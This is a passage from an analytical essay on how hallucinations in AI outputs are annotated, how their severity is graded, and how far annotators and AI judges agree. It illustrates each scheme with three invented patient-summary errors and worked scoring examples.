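Mishra and colleagues use six types instead, in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024). Their system is called FAVA, and the people who built its benchmark labelled errors as one of the following (the examples are again invented):

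- **Entity:** he entered hospital on "2 March".
- **Relation:** he "takes" penicillin, when he is allergic to it.
- **Contradictory:** "He has no known allergies."
- **Invented:** he has a disease that does not exist.
- **Subjective:** he is a pleasant man.
- **Unverifiable:** he smokes, although the note does not mention smoking.

*PFME* (2024) criticises these types as subjective and lacking standard criteria, especially the last three. It suggests first asking whether evidence can settle the statement, and then whether a small edit would fix it. Such types are useful for repairing text, since an entity error needs a replacement and an invented disease needs deleting. They are less useful for judging harm, because a wrong date and a wrong drug are both entity errors.

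The main weakness of spans is that people can agree on an error but disagree about where it starts and ends. In summary A, an annotator could mark "2", "2 March" or the whole sentence, so the same mistake could be 1, 7 or 50 characters long. In RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses but only 78.8% on spans. In Mu-SHROOM, another span benchmark, Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had marked the same output differently and found that one person's marks lay inside the other's in 22.3% of pairs. The share of characters marked is therefore a rough measure of how much of an answer is wrong.

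A span also doesn't show the correct text. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) notes that RAGTruth does not link the marked words to the matching words in the source. A doctor reading summary A would see that "2 March" is wrong but would still have to find the right date in the note.

The three summaries come out like this:

| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
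| Hallucinated sentences | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong entities | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Spans | "2 March" | "no known allergies" | Both sentences |

B looks no worse than A by any count, and it looks better when entities are counted. Smaller units help locate errors and measure their extent, but an annotator still has to rate their severity.

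### Partial support

Another option is to keep the sentence as the unit and add a label for sentences that are partly right. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises, does this in its RAG track. Teams submit systems whose answers cite a source for each sentence, and judges compare the sentence with the source. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, give three labels:

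- **Full support** (1 point): the source supports all the information in the sentence.
- **Partial support** (0.5 points): the source supports some of the information but not the rest.
- **No support** (0 points): the source supports none of it. A sentence without a citation also gets this label.

Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences. In practice, the judges check only the first citation of each sentence. An answer with one partially supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one sentence without a citation earns 1.5 points, so its weighted precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its weighted recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

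If every sentence cites the note, summary A scores 0.75 on both measures, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. B now scores lower than A, but only because its false statement has a sentence to itself. Joining the two sentences of each summary with "and" would make both A and B partially supported, with a score of 0.5. The partially supported label also covers both a sentence with one wrong detail out of ten and a sentence with nine. And since it measures only support, a sentence that the source contradicts gets the same label as one that the source doesn't mention.

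TREC tracks differ in how they score partial support. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which describes a sister track on writing reports, uses the same three labels but counts partial support as no support, because the label does not show which information is unsupported. This choice can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has five fully and five partially supported sentences, and another has seven fully supported and three unsupported ones. The first scores 75% and the second 70% if partial support earns half credit, but the first drops to 50% if it earns none.

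People and AI judges also disagree most about the middle label, partial support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared NIST's judges with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of sentences and sources. They chose the same label 56% of the time. Judging from the published counts, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.33 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The human judge agreed with GPT-4o in about two thirds of the cases where it chose full support, about three quarters where it chose no support, and only one third where it chose partial support.

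GPT-4o was also more generous, mostly because it chose partial support where people chose no support. One sentence claimed that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning about partners as she matured, but the source mentioned only that she was less naive. GPT-4o called this partial support, and the human judge called it no support, although part of the sentence clearly matches the source. If partial support gets half credit, the average score across all the pairs is 53% from the human labels and 64% from GPT-4o's. If it gets no credit, the averages are 41% and 46%, which reduces the gap from 11 points to 5.

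Agreement rose to 72% on another 4,165 pairs, where the human judges could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. They may simply have accepted its suggestion, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were better. Thakur and colleagues also asked an independent person to judge 537 of the disagreements again. On the disagreements from the first set, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that AI judges can be a reliable alternative. But across the 537 cases, the NIST judges most often chose no support, GPT-4o partial support and the independent judge full support. With only one extra judge, these results could just as well mean that the boundaries between the labels are unclear.

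For the 2025 track, Upadhyay and colleagues used an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the AI judge. It ranked the systems much as people did, but gave nearly all of them higher scores. People rated one system's precision at 49%, while the model rated it at 80%. The report gives no rate of agreement for individual sentences, so it is hard to tell whether the labels have become more consistent since 2024.

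According to Irankhah and colleagues, the 2026 guidelines still reward citation support, but the official results in their paper contain no support scores. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026), by another team in the track, also reports official results without support scores. In their own tests, Irankhah and colleagues scored support as 0, 0.5 or 1 and found an easy way to improve precision. An AI model deleted every citation it judged to give no support and kept those that gave partial support, which raised precision from 0.725 to 0.926 and left recall at 0.731. This removed only citations, so any unsupported statements stayed in the text. In the answers that Irankhah and colleagues submitted, 24% of the sentences had no citation.

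### Errors with no words to mark

An omission leaves nothing to mark. If summary B left out its second sentence, it would pass under all four units, although Mr Lee would be in almost as much danger as before.

To catch omissions, annotators have to start from the source. They list the facts that a good answer should contain and check whether each is there. TREC calls these facts nuggets and divides them into "vital" ones, which a good answer must include, and "okay" ones, which are useful but not essential. Annotators judge whether the answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all, and the 2025 track's main measure is the share of vital nuggets with full support. For Mr Lee, a doctor might list the pneumonia and the penicillin allergy as vital and the date as okay. Summary A would then score 100% because it contains both vital facts, B would score 50% because it contains one, and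 C would score 0%. B's score would be the same whether it denied the allergy or left it out. The measure separates A from B for the right reason, because the doctor decided in advance that the allergy matters more than the date.

That decision has a large effect on the results. Zendel and colleagues report that, on the same 25 questions in the 2026 track, the median system covered 49% of the vital nuggets when people had written the list and 16% when an AI system had. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the answers against both lists, so the lists probably account for most of the difference. Nugget scoring also doesn't penalise anything extra, so a summary that contained both vital facts and an invented heart condition would still score 100%. Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers tended to cover more nuggets, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 for the AI-written lists, but they caution that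 the systems that wrote longer answers also differed in other ways. A benchmark therefore needs nuggets to detect missing facts, along with spans or claims to detect false statements.

Contradictions between two sentences are also hard to mark. Suppose a summary says that Mr Lee has never smoked and later says that he gave up smoking last year. The note supports neither statement, so an annotator could mark both, but two separate marks would not show that the statements contradict each other. Recording the contradiction requires a link between the two spans. The problem is worse if there is no source to check against, because the annotator knows that at least one statement is false but not which one.

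A statement can also be true and supported but misleading. Suppose the note added that Mr Lee took penicillin safely in 2010 and became allergic in 2019. A summary that mentions only the 2010 treatment is accurate, but it suggests that penicillin is safe for him. RAGTruth's subtle conflict comes closest to covering this, since it includes changes to the intended meaning, but an annotator would have to mark a true sentence as the error. Checking for a nugget about the allergy would reveal the omission, but not that the sentence about 2010 makes it worse. A comment or a label on the whole answer may work better here than a mark in the text.

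### Merging marks

A fixed rule can turn marked spans into coarser labels. Liu and colleagues applied one such rule, the one-span rule, to RAGTruth. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses RAGTruth and calculates every score for whole answers. A fixed rule can also merge claim labels into a sentence label, so that a sentence has full support if all its claims are supported and partial support if only some are.

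Detailed scores and labels can usually be merged in more than one way. Sawczyn and colleagues score a sentence by taking either the average or the maximum of its facts' scores. If one of four facts is certainly false and the other three are certainly true, the average is 0.25 and the maximum is 1. If all four are certainly false, both are 1, so the maximum does not distinguish between the two sentences. They also used a dataset of biographies with sentences labeled for major and minor inaccuracies, and merged the two labels into a single "hallucination" class, as earlier work had done. The original labels still exist, so others can separate the two again.

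Converting a coarse label into finer ones requires information that the coarse label doesn't contain, unless the label is clean, in which case every word is clean too. The first sentence of summary A has nine words. If we know only that the sentence is hallucinated, the error could be in any of $2^9-1=511$ non-empty sets of those words. *CORTEX* needed labels for individual tokens (words and pieces of words), but one of its two datasets had labels only for sentences, so it marked every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. In summary A, this would correctly mark "2 March" but also mark seven words that are fine, including "pneumonia". A detector that flagged only the date would then be penalized for missing the rest.

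## How can the severity of an error be defined?

Marking the wrong words in a summary of Mr Lee's note doesn't show how much they matter, so some datasets also grade severity. Researchers define severity differently. Some scales measure how much of the text is wrong, while others measure how far it departs from the truth, how confident and specific the invented text is, or what harm could follow. Only a scale of harm directly measures how much an error matters to the person who relies on the output.

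### How much of the text is wrong

The simplest scales count the words affected. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators marked hallucinations and omissions in machine translations between nine pairs of languages, in both directions. Under its guidelines, one or two hallucinated words make a "word-level" hallucination, three or more make a "partial" one, and a "full" one covers everything except perhaps a word or two. The same levels apply to source words that the translation leaves out.

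By word count alone, the error in summary A ("2 March") would be graded word-level, B ("no known allergies") partial and C full. B ranks above A only because of its phrasing, even though the order looks sensible. If B had said "no allergies", it would be word-level too. A translation that dropped "not" from "do not give penicillin" would also be graded word-level, the mildest grade.

HalOmi's definition of a hallucination is also narrower than most. Under its guidelines, a wrong word is a mistranslation if it belongs to the same general category of meaning as the source word. "2 March" in place of "3 March" would therefore not count as a hallucination. Judged word by word, even much of C could count as mistranslation, because it gives a date and a diagnosis where the note does.

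Counting larger units has the same weakness. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a check of 341 AI summaries of customer reviews, which found no errors in 84% of the summaries. It classes a misrepresentation as "minor" if the summary gets exactly one aspect of the product wrong and "major" if it gets more than one wrong. Misreporting a kettle's colour and the shape of its handle would therefore be a major error, but wrongly saying that the kettle never overheats would be a minor one.

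Experimental evidence suggests that readers don't judge errors by size. In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions*, Van Miltenburg and colleagues (2020) asked Chinese speakers to rate descriptions that each differed from a correct one by a single character. The ratings still differed significantly between kinds of error. However, the participants were rating quality and weren't relying on the descriptions for anything.

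### How far the text departs from the truth

A second approach is to compare the meaning of the text with the truth or the source. The biographies that Sawczyn and colleagues used come from a dataset called WikiBio-GPT3, which *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced. GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style articles, and annotators gave each of the 1,908 sentences one of three labels:

- **Accurate** (score 0): the information is correct. This was 27.0% of sentences.
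- **Minor inaccurate** (0.5): some of the information is false, but the sentence is related to the topic (33.1%).
- **Major inaccurate** (1): the sentence is entirely hallucinated, which the guidelines equate with being unrelated to the topic (39.9%).

Only C is clearly major. The definition of "major" combines two conditions, and a sentence can meet one without the other. "He has no known allergies" is entirely false, but it is about the right patient and a relevant subject. If relevance is the deciding condition, the sentence is a minor inaccuracy, like the wrong date in A.

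*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) presents HILT, a dataset of 75,000 passages that 15 models wrote in response to news tweets and political claims. It has three levels. A "mild" hallucination is superficial in its impact, a "moderate" one introduces facts that are fictitious or tangential to the topic, and an "alarming" one adds information radically unlike the topic of the prompt. The bottom level is about impact, but the top one is about distance from the topic. A would be mild and C alarming. B is probably moderate, because a false statement about Mr Lee's allergies is still on topic, however dangerous it is. (ERRORQUAKE's 0-to-4 scale also mostly measures the size of the falsehood.)

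Some researchers choose an error's severity before generating it. Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, gave GPT-4o-mini paragraphs from research papers and told it to corrupt them at a random "noise level". Level 1 is a subtle substitution that hardly affects the core meaning, level 2 could mislead an inattentive reader, and level 3 substantially distorts the paragraph. The grade is therefore the severity the researchers requested, which may differ from the severity the model produced. They generated five versions of each paragraph and kept the one that best combined fluency with distance from the original, so even a level 1 error is likely to be among the more distorted of its five versions.

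For speech recognition, *HALAS* defines a minor hallucination as one with low impact, a moderate one as partly obscuring the content or shifting the context, and a severe one as contradicting or altering the meaning. Many of the hallucinations in its recordings of companies' earnings calls were stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay", which are usually harmless, but "yes" was also common. A stray "yes" is filler in the middle of a speech, but it is a false statement after an analyst asks whether profits will fall. The scale is also ambiguous for summary A, because its wrong date contradicts the note but has little impact.

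The difference between distance and harm is especially clear in medical images. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, discuss a "hallucination index" for AI-processed scans, which measures the statistical distance between the AI's image and a reference image. They point out that nobody knows which values of the index count as severe. The index also doesn't account for where the false detail is. In a cancer scan, an invented hot spot in the liver or lungs could affect the diagnosis much more than a similar one in the bowel. They suggest giving more weight to errors in diagnostically important organs, which would make the index a rough measure of harm.

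### How confident and specific the invention is

Several studies of models that read images grade the manner of the false claim. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, showed three models 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as a name badge with unreadable text. They asked for the detail in five increasingly forceful ways, and GPT-4o-mini scored the responses:

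1. The model refuses to give the detail.
2. It describes the object but doesn't attempt an answer.
3. It gives a vague, partial or hedged guess.
4. It confidently gives one specific answer.
5. It gives an elaborate or structured invention.

This is essentially the scale that Jiang and colleagues cut at 3 to get a yes-or-no label. The judge sees the request and the response but not the image, so it grades only the wording. In one example, a model wrote that a watch "seems to read approximately 3:13" and, after the most forceful request, that the time "is 3:13". The first answer would score 3 and the second 4 under the published definitions, although both give the same invented time.

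Hedging can reduce harm, because a reader who sees "seems to" may check, but the scale ignores what the claim is about.

*HorusEye* (2026), a study of AI analysis of emergency scenes, combines the number of inventions with the tone of the response:

$$H=\text{fabrication}+0.5\times\text{overconfidence}-0.3\times\text{uncertainty}$$

Fabrication is the number of things the response mentions that are not in the image. Overconfidence covers words such as "definitely", and uncertainty covers phrases such as "might be". Higher scores are supposed to mean more dangerous hallucinations, and a negative score means that the model was appropriately uncertain. If the last two terms also count phrases, a response with one invented casualty and four hedges scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. It would count as safe under the formula, even though it could lead rescuers to search a burning building for someone who was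 never there.

### What harm could follow

To rate an error by its harm, someone has to imagine what a reader would do with it. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) asked five family doctors to correct notes of 57 mock consultations. Each consultation had five notes, four by AI models and one by the doctor who ran it. The evaluators listed every incorrect statement and omission, and ticked "critical" if the information was of essential clinical importance, "specifically, if the error would lead to medico-legal liability".

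One of the human-written notes had an error of each kind. It described a patient's vomiting as "mainly bilious", which the patient had not said, and it wrongly reported that his wife was vomiting too. The published example tags the first error as critical and the second as non-critical. (Reiter, a co-author of the study, later used a similar pair to argue for grading severity.) But the clinician who led the evaluation thought "bilious" might just be the doctor's usual word for vomit without warning signs. So whether the error is critical may depend on how the next doctor reads the word.

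Liability is also an imperfect substitute for harm. A hospital could be liable for a consent-form error that never affected the patient's health, while an error that caused a week of unnecessary pain might never lead to a claim.

The most detailed clinical framework comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They classed an error as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and as "minor" otherwise. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly having GPT-4 write notes from transcripts. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. This may be the paper that Wang cites in ERRORQUAKE, though it uses two grades and then five, not three.

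| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999, in the notes | 49,590, in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that screened only for hallucinations would miss 77% of the major errors.

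The rate of 1.47% pools good and bad ways of prompting the model, so it doesn't describe any one system. In the worst, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, 30% of the total from all 18 experiments.

Grading also affected which prompt looked best. A revised prompt led to slightly more hallucinations than the original, but most of them were minor, and both major and minor omissions fell. Counting hallucinations without grading them would have favoured the original prompt.

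The paper's comparison with human doctors is less convincing. Asgari and colleagues report that their two best set-ups made fewer errors per note than Moramarco and colleagues found in doctors' notes. One of these set-ups made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, but the human figures of about 1 error and 4 omissions per note include errors of every grade. Including minor omissions, that set-up left out 84 items, or 3.4 per note, close to the human figure. In Asgari and colleagues' own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. Asgari and colleagues all worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts, and two of them scored the harm.

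For major errors, the framework adds five levels of harm, adapted from the rules for medical devices:

| Worst outcome | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Death, permanent incapacity, or severe injury without a quick recovery | Major | Catastrophic |
| Severe injury with a quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major |
| Minor injury without a quick recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Significant | Considerable |
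| Minor injury with a quick recovery, upset or inconvenience | Minor | Significant |

Summary B could kill Mr Lee, so its harm is "major" (the word has a different meaning here from the first grading). The harm would be "catastrophic" only if the error endangered several patients, for example if the same fault deleted allergies from every summary. The framework estimates risk by combining the level of harm with the likelihood of the error, which ranges from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%).

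That likelihood is how often the error appears in the notes, not how often it hurts someone. A fuller calculation would have four parts:

$$\text{expected harm}=P(\text{error})\times P(\text{missed}\mid\text{error})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{missed})\times\text{size of harm}$$

The second part, the chance that nobody notices, separates B from C. If nobody corrects C, Mr Lee's doctor may treat him for a broken hip and won't know about the penicillin allergy, so C is at least as bad as B. But most doctors would notice that C names another patient. Suppose they miss B 80% of the time and C 5% of the time, and that both do the same harm if missed. B then has 16 times the expected harm of C. Grading an error by the harm it would do "if nobody corrected it" leaves out this difference. That may be the right choice if software copies the summary straight into a prescribing system, where no one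 would notice the wrong name.

Harm can also mean harm to a business. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied AI-written highlights of hotels for the travel site trivago. They graded 60 passages that crowd workers had marked as errors:

| Business impact | Definition | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | There was no actual error | 32 |
| Low | Clients are unlikely to complain | 13 |
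| Medium | Clients might complain, but without asking for compensation | 13 |
| High | Clients are likely to ask for compensation, or the company's reputation is at significant risk | 2 |

Only two of the 28 real errors had a high impact. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and it seems to contain equal numbers of three types of error, which may not be equally common in practice. Unlike the other levels, the lowest level marks a mistake by the annotator. It does not mean that the error was harmless.

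This scale could put C first when applied to a hospital. If Mrs Khan is a real patient, a summary that reveals her broken hip to Mr Lee breaches her privacy, and she could ask for compensation even if every doctor ignored the error. The order of B and C therefore depends on whether the scale measures harm to Mr Lee or to the hospital.

Few clinical studies grade harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risks to patients. Large recent evaluations can also leave out harm grades. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August preprint on a tool that summarises patient records in a group of seven hospitals. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven per summary, but the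 article doesn't grade their harm. If 44% of those were major, as in Asgari and colleagues' data, a typical summary would contain about three major errors. If 5% were, about one summary in three would contain one, assuming the errors were spread out. The hospitals would need to respond very differently in the two cases.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of AI advice on treating strokes, rates harm from 1 (not harmful) to 3 (highly harmful) and reports it separately from errors. Readers can therefore see whether fewer errors also mean safer advice. Using several AI agents instead of one model reduced the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. The average clinical safety score, which is also reported separately, rose more modestly, from 3.70 to 4.01.

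### The three summaries on each scale

The table places the summaries on the scales above. The grades are estimates based on the published definitions, some of which were written for images, speech or translations.

| Scale | What it mainly measures | A: wrong date | B: allergy denied | C: another patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalOmi, by word count alone | Amount | Word-level | Partial | Full |
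| Review summaries | Amount | Minor | Minor | Major |
| WikiBio-GPT3, worst sentence | Distance from the topic | Minor | Minor, if relevance decides | Major |
| HILT | Impact, then distance | Mild | Moderate | Alarming |
| HALAS | Change of meaning | Minor or severe | Severe | Severe |
| Hong and colleagues | Confidence and detail | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Moramarco and colleagues | Clinical importance and liability | Not critical | Critical | Critical |
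| Asgari and colleagues, first grade | Harm if uncorrected | Minor | Major | Major |
| Schmidtová and colleagues, adapted | Harm to the organisation | Low | High, if Mr Lee is hurt | High, if Mrs Khan is real |
| Expected harm to Mr Lee | Harm, allowing for correction | Lowest | Highest | Between the two |

C has or shares the highest grade on every published scale. B alone has the highest grade only when the grade accounts for the chance that a doctor will notice the error. The clinical scales at least separate B from A, which three of the other scales do not.

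### Does severity belong to the text or to its use?

A wrong date is usually trivial in a biography, but in a court filing it can make a claim look as if it was filed too late. The severity of the error in Mr Lee's admission date could change in the same way. Suppose staff first gave him antibiotics on the evening of 3 March, and he later sues the hospital for the delay. He waited a few hours according to the correct date, but a day or more according to the date in summary A, so the previously harmless error becomes the most important one in the case.

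*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire for users of AI models, supports this view. It argues that research has measured what hallucinations are and how often they occur, but has largely neglected how users interpret them, which determines the practical consequences. According to Reiter, the reader can even affect whether a statement is an error. A tourist attraction 10 km away may be "close" for someone with a car, but not for someone on foot.

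There are still good reasons to grade the text itself. Two people can count hallucinated words without agreeing on who will read them, and the count stays valid if the text is later used for something else. Measures of extent and distance also help developers decide what to fix. Summary C suggests that the system retrieved the wrong record, while Summary A suggests a copying error. Some errors, such as an invented drug in a prescription, are also dangerous in almost any realistic use.

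The prescription example works because nearly everyone uses prescriptions for the same purpose. The text often reveals its likely use, so an annotator who sees a court filing can grade its dates strictly without further instructions. This doesn't help with documents that have several kinds of reader, such as a hospital summary:

| Error | Doctor treating Mr Lee tonight | Billing clerk | Lawyer in the case about the delay |
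|---|---|---|---|
| Admission date one day early | Low | High | High |
| Penicillin allergy denied | High | Low | Low, unless staff gave him penicillin |

No single grade for each error would suit all three. Averaging the grades would hide that the doctor and the clerk rank the errors in opposite orders.

A general benchmark therefore has two options. It can specify a reader and a purpose, as the clinical studies do, and tell annotators to grade for, say, a doctor who has never met the patient and won't see the original note. Those grades have a clear meaning, but a lawyer can't use them. Or it can record the type of each error and let users decide how severe each type is, so a hospital and a law firm could grade the same errors differently. *BooookScore* (2023), a study of AI summaries of books, records error types and deliberately gives them no severity weights, unlike the schemes common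 in translation.

Error types help users grade severity only if they are specific enough. Schmidtová and colleagues found that information contradicting the hotel's description most often had a higher business impact, followed by information that could not be checked against it. But this is only a tendency, and even "wrong date" covers errors in both Mr Lee's admission date and the date of his last drug dose. "Admission date, one day early" gives a user enough information to grade the error, but annotators would need many such types, and some errors would fit none of them. Keeping the wrong text beside the correct text would let users grade the exceptions themselves.

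Even when the reader and purpose are fixed, people can disagree about how severe an error is. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, clinicians agreed less about the safety of health advice than about its other qualities. The researchers suggest that the clinicians may differ in how much risk they tolerate. For example, one doctor might call leaving out a penicillin allergy a major error whenever penicillin is a possible treatment, while another might call it minor because nurses routinely ask about allergies before giving the drug.

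## Do annotators and AI judges agree on the grades?

When doctors grade the same error differently, a benchmark's results depend on which doctor did the grading. To test for this, researchers have several people grade the same outputs independently and measure how often they agree.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement can look high when the errors that matter are rare. Suppose two doctors review the same 100 errors and each call 5 of them major, but only 2 of those are the same. They agree on 94 errors (2 that both call major and 92 that neither does). Yet they disagree about 6 of the 8 errors that at least one of them considers major. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

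$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each doctor assigned the same number of major grades at random. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.94 and $p_e$ is 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37.

For ordered grades, ordinary kappa has another flaw, because it treats "mild" against "severe" as no worse than "mild" against "moderate". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with the distance between the grades:

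$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average cost of the observed disagreements and $D_e$ is the average cost expected by chance. A common choice of cost is the squared distance, which is 1 for grades one step apart and 4 for grades two steps apart. Suppose two pairs of annotators each grade 100 errors, and every annotator calls 40 of them mild, 20 moderate and 40 severe:

| | Ann and Ben | Cara and Dan |
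|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 80 | 80 |
| One step apart | 20 | 0 |
| Two steps apart | 0 | 20 |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The average disagreement weight is 0.2 for Ann and Ben and 0.8 for Cara and Dan, compared with 1.6 expected by chance. If a two-step disagreement had a weight of 2 instead of 4, the weighted kappas would be 0.79 and 0.58, so a published kappa is hard to interpret without its weights. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, has the same form but also works with more than two annotators and with missing grades.

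### Severity and doubt

A soft label, the share of annotators who marked something, is easy to mistake for a grade because it is also a number. Here are some invented votes by five annotators on statements about Mr Lee:

| Statement | Votes for "hallucination" | Soft label | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He entered hospital on 2 March" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | Low |
| "He has no known allergies" | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | High |
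| "His pneumonia is serious" | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | Low |
| "Penicillin upsets his stomach" | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | High |

A soft label of 0.4 means that two people voted yes and three voted no. Nobody estimated how much of the statement was wrong, so the label doesn't mean that 40% of it is. It also doesn't mean that the error is mild. The sentence about Mr Lee's stomach is dangerous, even though most of these annotators voted no.

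Averaging severity grades can cause the same confusion. If two doctors grade an error 0 for harm and three grade it 3, the average is 1.8, which looks like a moderate error even though no doctor graded it as moderate.

### Five votes on each output

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations in 4,000 short English outputs (translations, paraphrases and dictionary-style definitions). For each output, five online workers answered yes or no to whether a reference text supported all of it. The majority answer became the binary label, and the share of workers who saw a hallucination became the soft label.

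The workers split three to two on about 30% of the outputs. In one disputed case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" covers anything people smoke or only tobacco. Two workers who judged the same output agreed between 54% and 82% of the time, depending on how many of the other outputs had a single dissenter.

The split votes show that people disagree, but they don't establish that hallucination is a "gradient phenomenon", as Mickus and colleagues conclude, since people can also disagree about a statement that is entirely true or entirely false. Some of the splits may come from mistakes rather than real ambiguity. If every output had a clear right answer and each worker independently got 22% of them wrong, about 29% of the outputs would still split three to two. The quality checks can't rule this out, because two opposite answers can both pass them. The researchers reviewed 200 answers,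 half of them from the five fastest workers, who spent about ten seconds on each output. They accepted every answer because they could reconstruct a reason for it.

Five votes also give only a rough estimate of what a larger group would think. The standard error of a share $p$ from $n$ annotators is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If half of all possible annotators would call an output hallucinated, the share estimated from a random panel of five has a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 100 annotators. The majority label is unstable too. If 40% of all possible annotators would call an output hallucinated, a random panel of five would have a majority for "hallucinated" about 32% of the time.

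The competition ranked its 42 teams by how often their detectors matched the majority label. The best accuracy was 84.7% when teams had no access to the model that wrote the outputs, and 81.3% when they did. Mickus and colleagues point out that a detector could score about 85% by getting the clear cases right and guessing on the split ones, but a detector that was right on 90% of the clear cases and 72% of the split ones would score the same. Human workers make a better comparison. One of the five workers, chosen at random, would match the majority on 60% of the split outputs and 80% to 100% of the clear ones, or 74% to 88% overall. The best detectors therefore matched the majority about as often as a typical worker, even though the worker's own vote counts towards that majority.

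SHROOM also compared the detectors' probabilities with the soft labels using a rank correlation, and the top score was 0.77. The correlation measures whether detectors gave higher probabilities to outputs that more workers rejected, not whether a probability of 0.4 corresponds to two votes out of five.

### Votes on every character

The next competition, Mu-SHROOM (2025), applied the same method to individual characters in AI answers to questions in 14 languages. Annotators marked the spans they considered wrong. Each character's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it, and its binary label is "hallucinated" if more than half did. In the Chinese part, up to six people marked each answer.

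The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked by both the detector and the answer key, divided by the number marked by either. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the system with the best average rank among 43 teams. The system searches the web for relevant text, uses a language model to find claims that the text doesn't support, and locates those claims in the answer. The highest IoU the paper reports for each language ranges from 0.47 in Chinese to 0.79 in Italian.

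Huang and colleagues also marked the English validation set themselves. Their marks had an average IoU of 0.43 with the official labels, and their best annotator reached 0.48. Their best system reached 0.57, which they describe as better than human accuracy. However, they had tuned the system's prompts on the official labels, while their annotators may have followed different guidelines and did not have the exact reference texts. The result may show only that the system learned the official annotators' habits.

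Those habits could be hard to infer from the instructions. Liu and Chen (2025) point out in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that the guidelines defined hallucinations as unsupported content but also described them as answers that are "more specific than" they should be. Under the second description, an annotator could mark "Beijing, China" in an answer about an Olympic medal as unnecessary detail, even if it is true.

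The Chinese labels look especially unreliable. A baseline that marked every character as hallucinated came seventh out of 26 on Chinese, ahead of Huang and colleagues (ninth) and Liu and Chen (18th). In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, the average agreement between pairs of Chinese annotators was 46%, below the 50% expected if they had tossed a coin for each character. This could happen if some people marked whole sentences and others marked single words, but it could also point to a problem with the calculation.

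### Separate labels for the grey area

Instead of counting votes, annotators can label the reason for the doubt. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, do this in VeriGray, a benchmark of 2,044 sentences from AI summaries. Two of its labels cover disputed cases:

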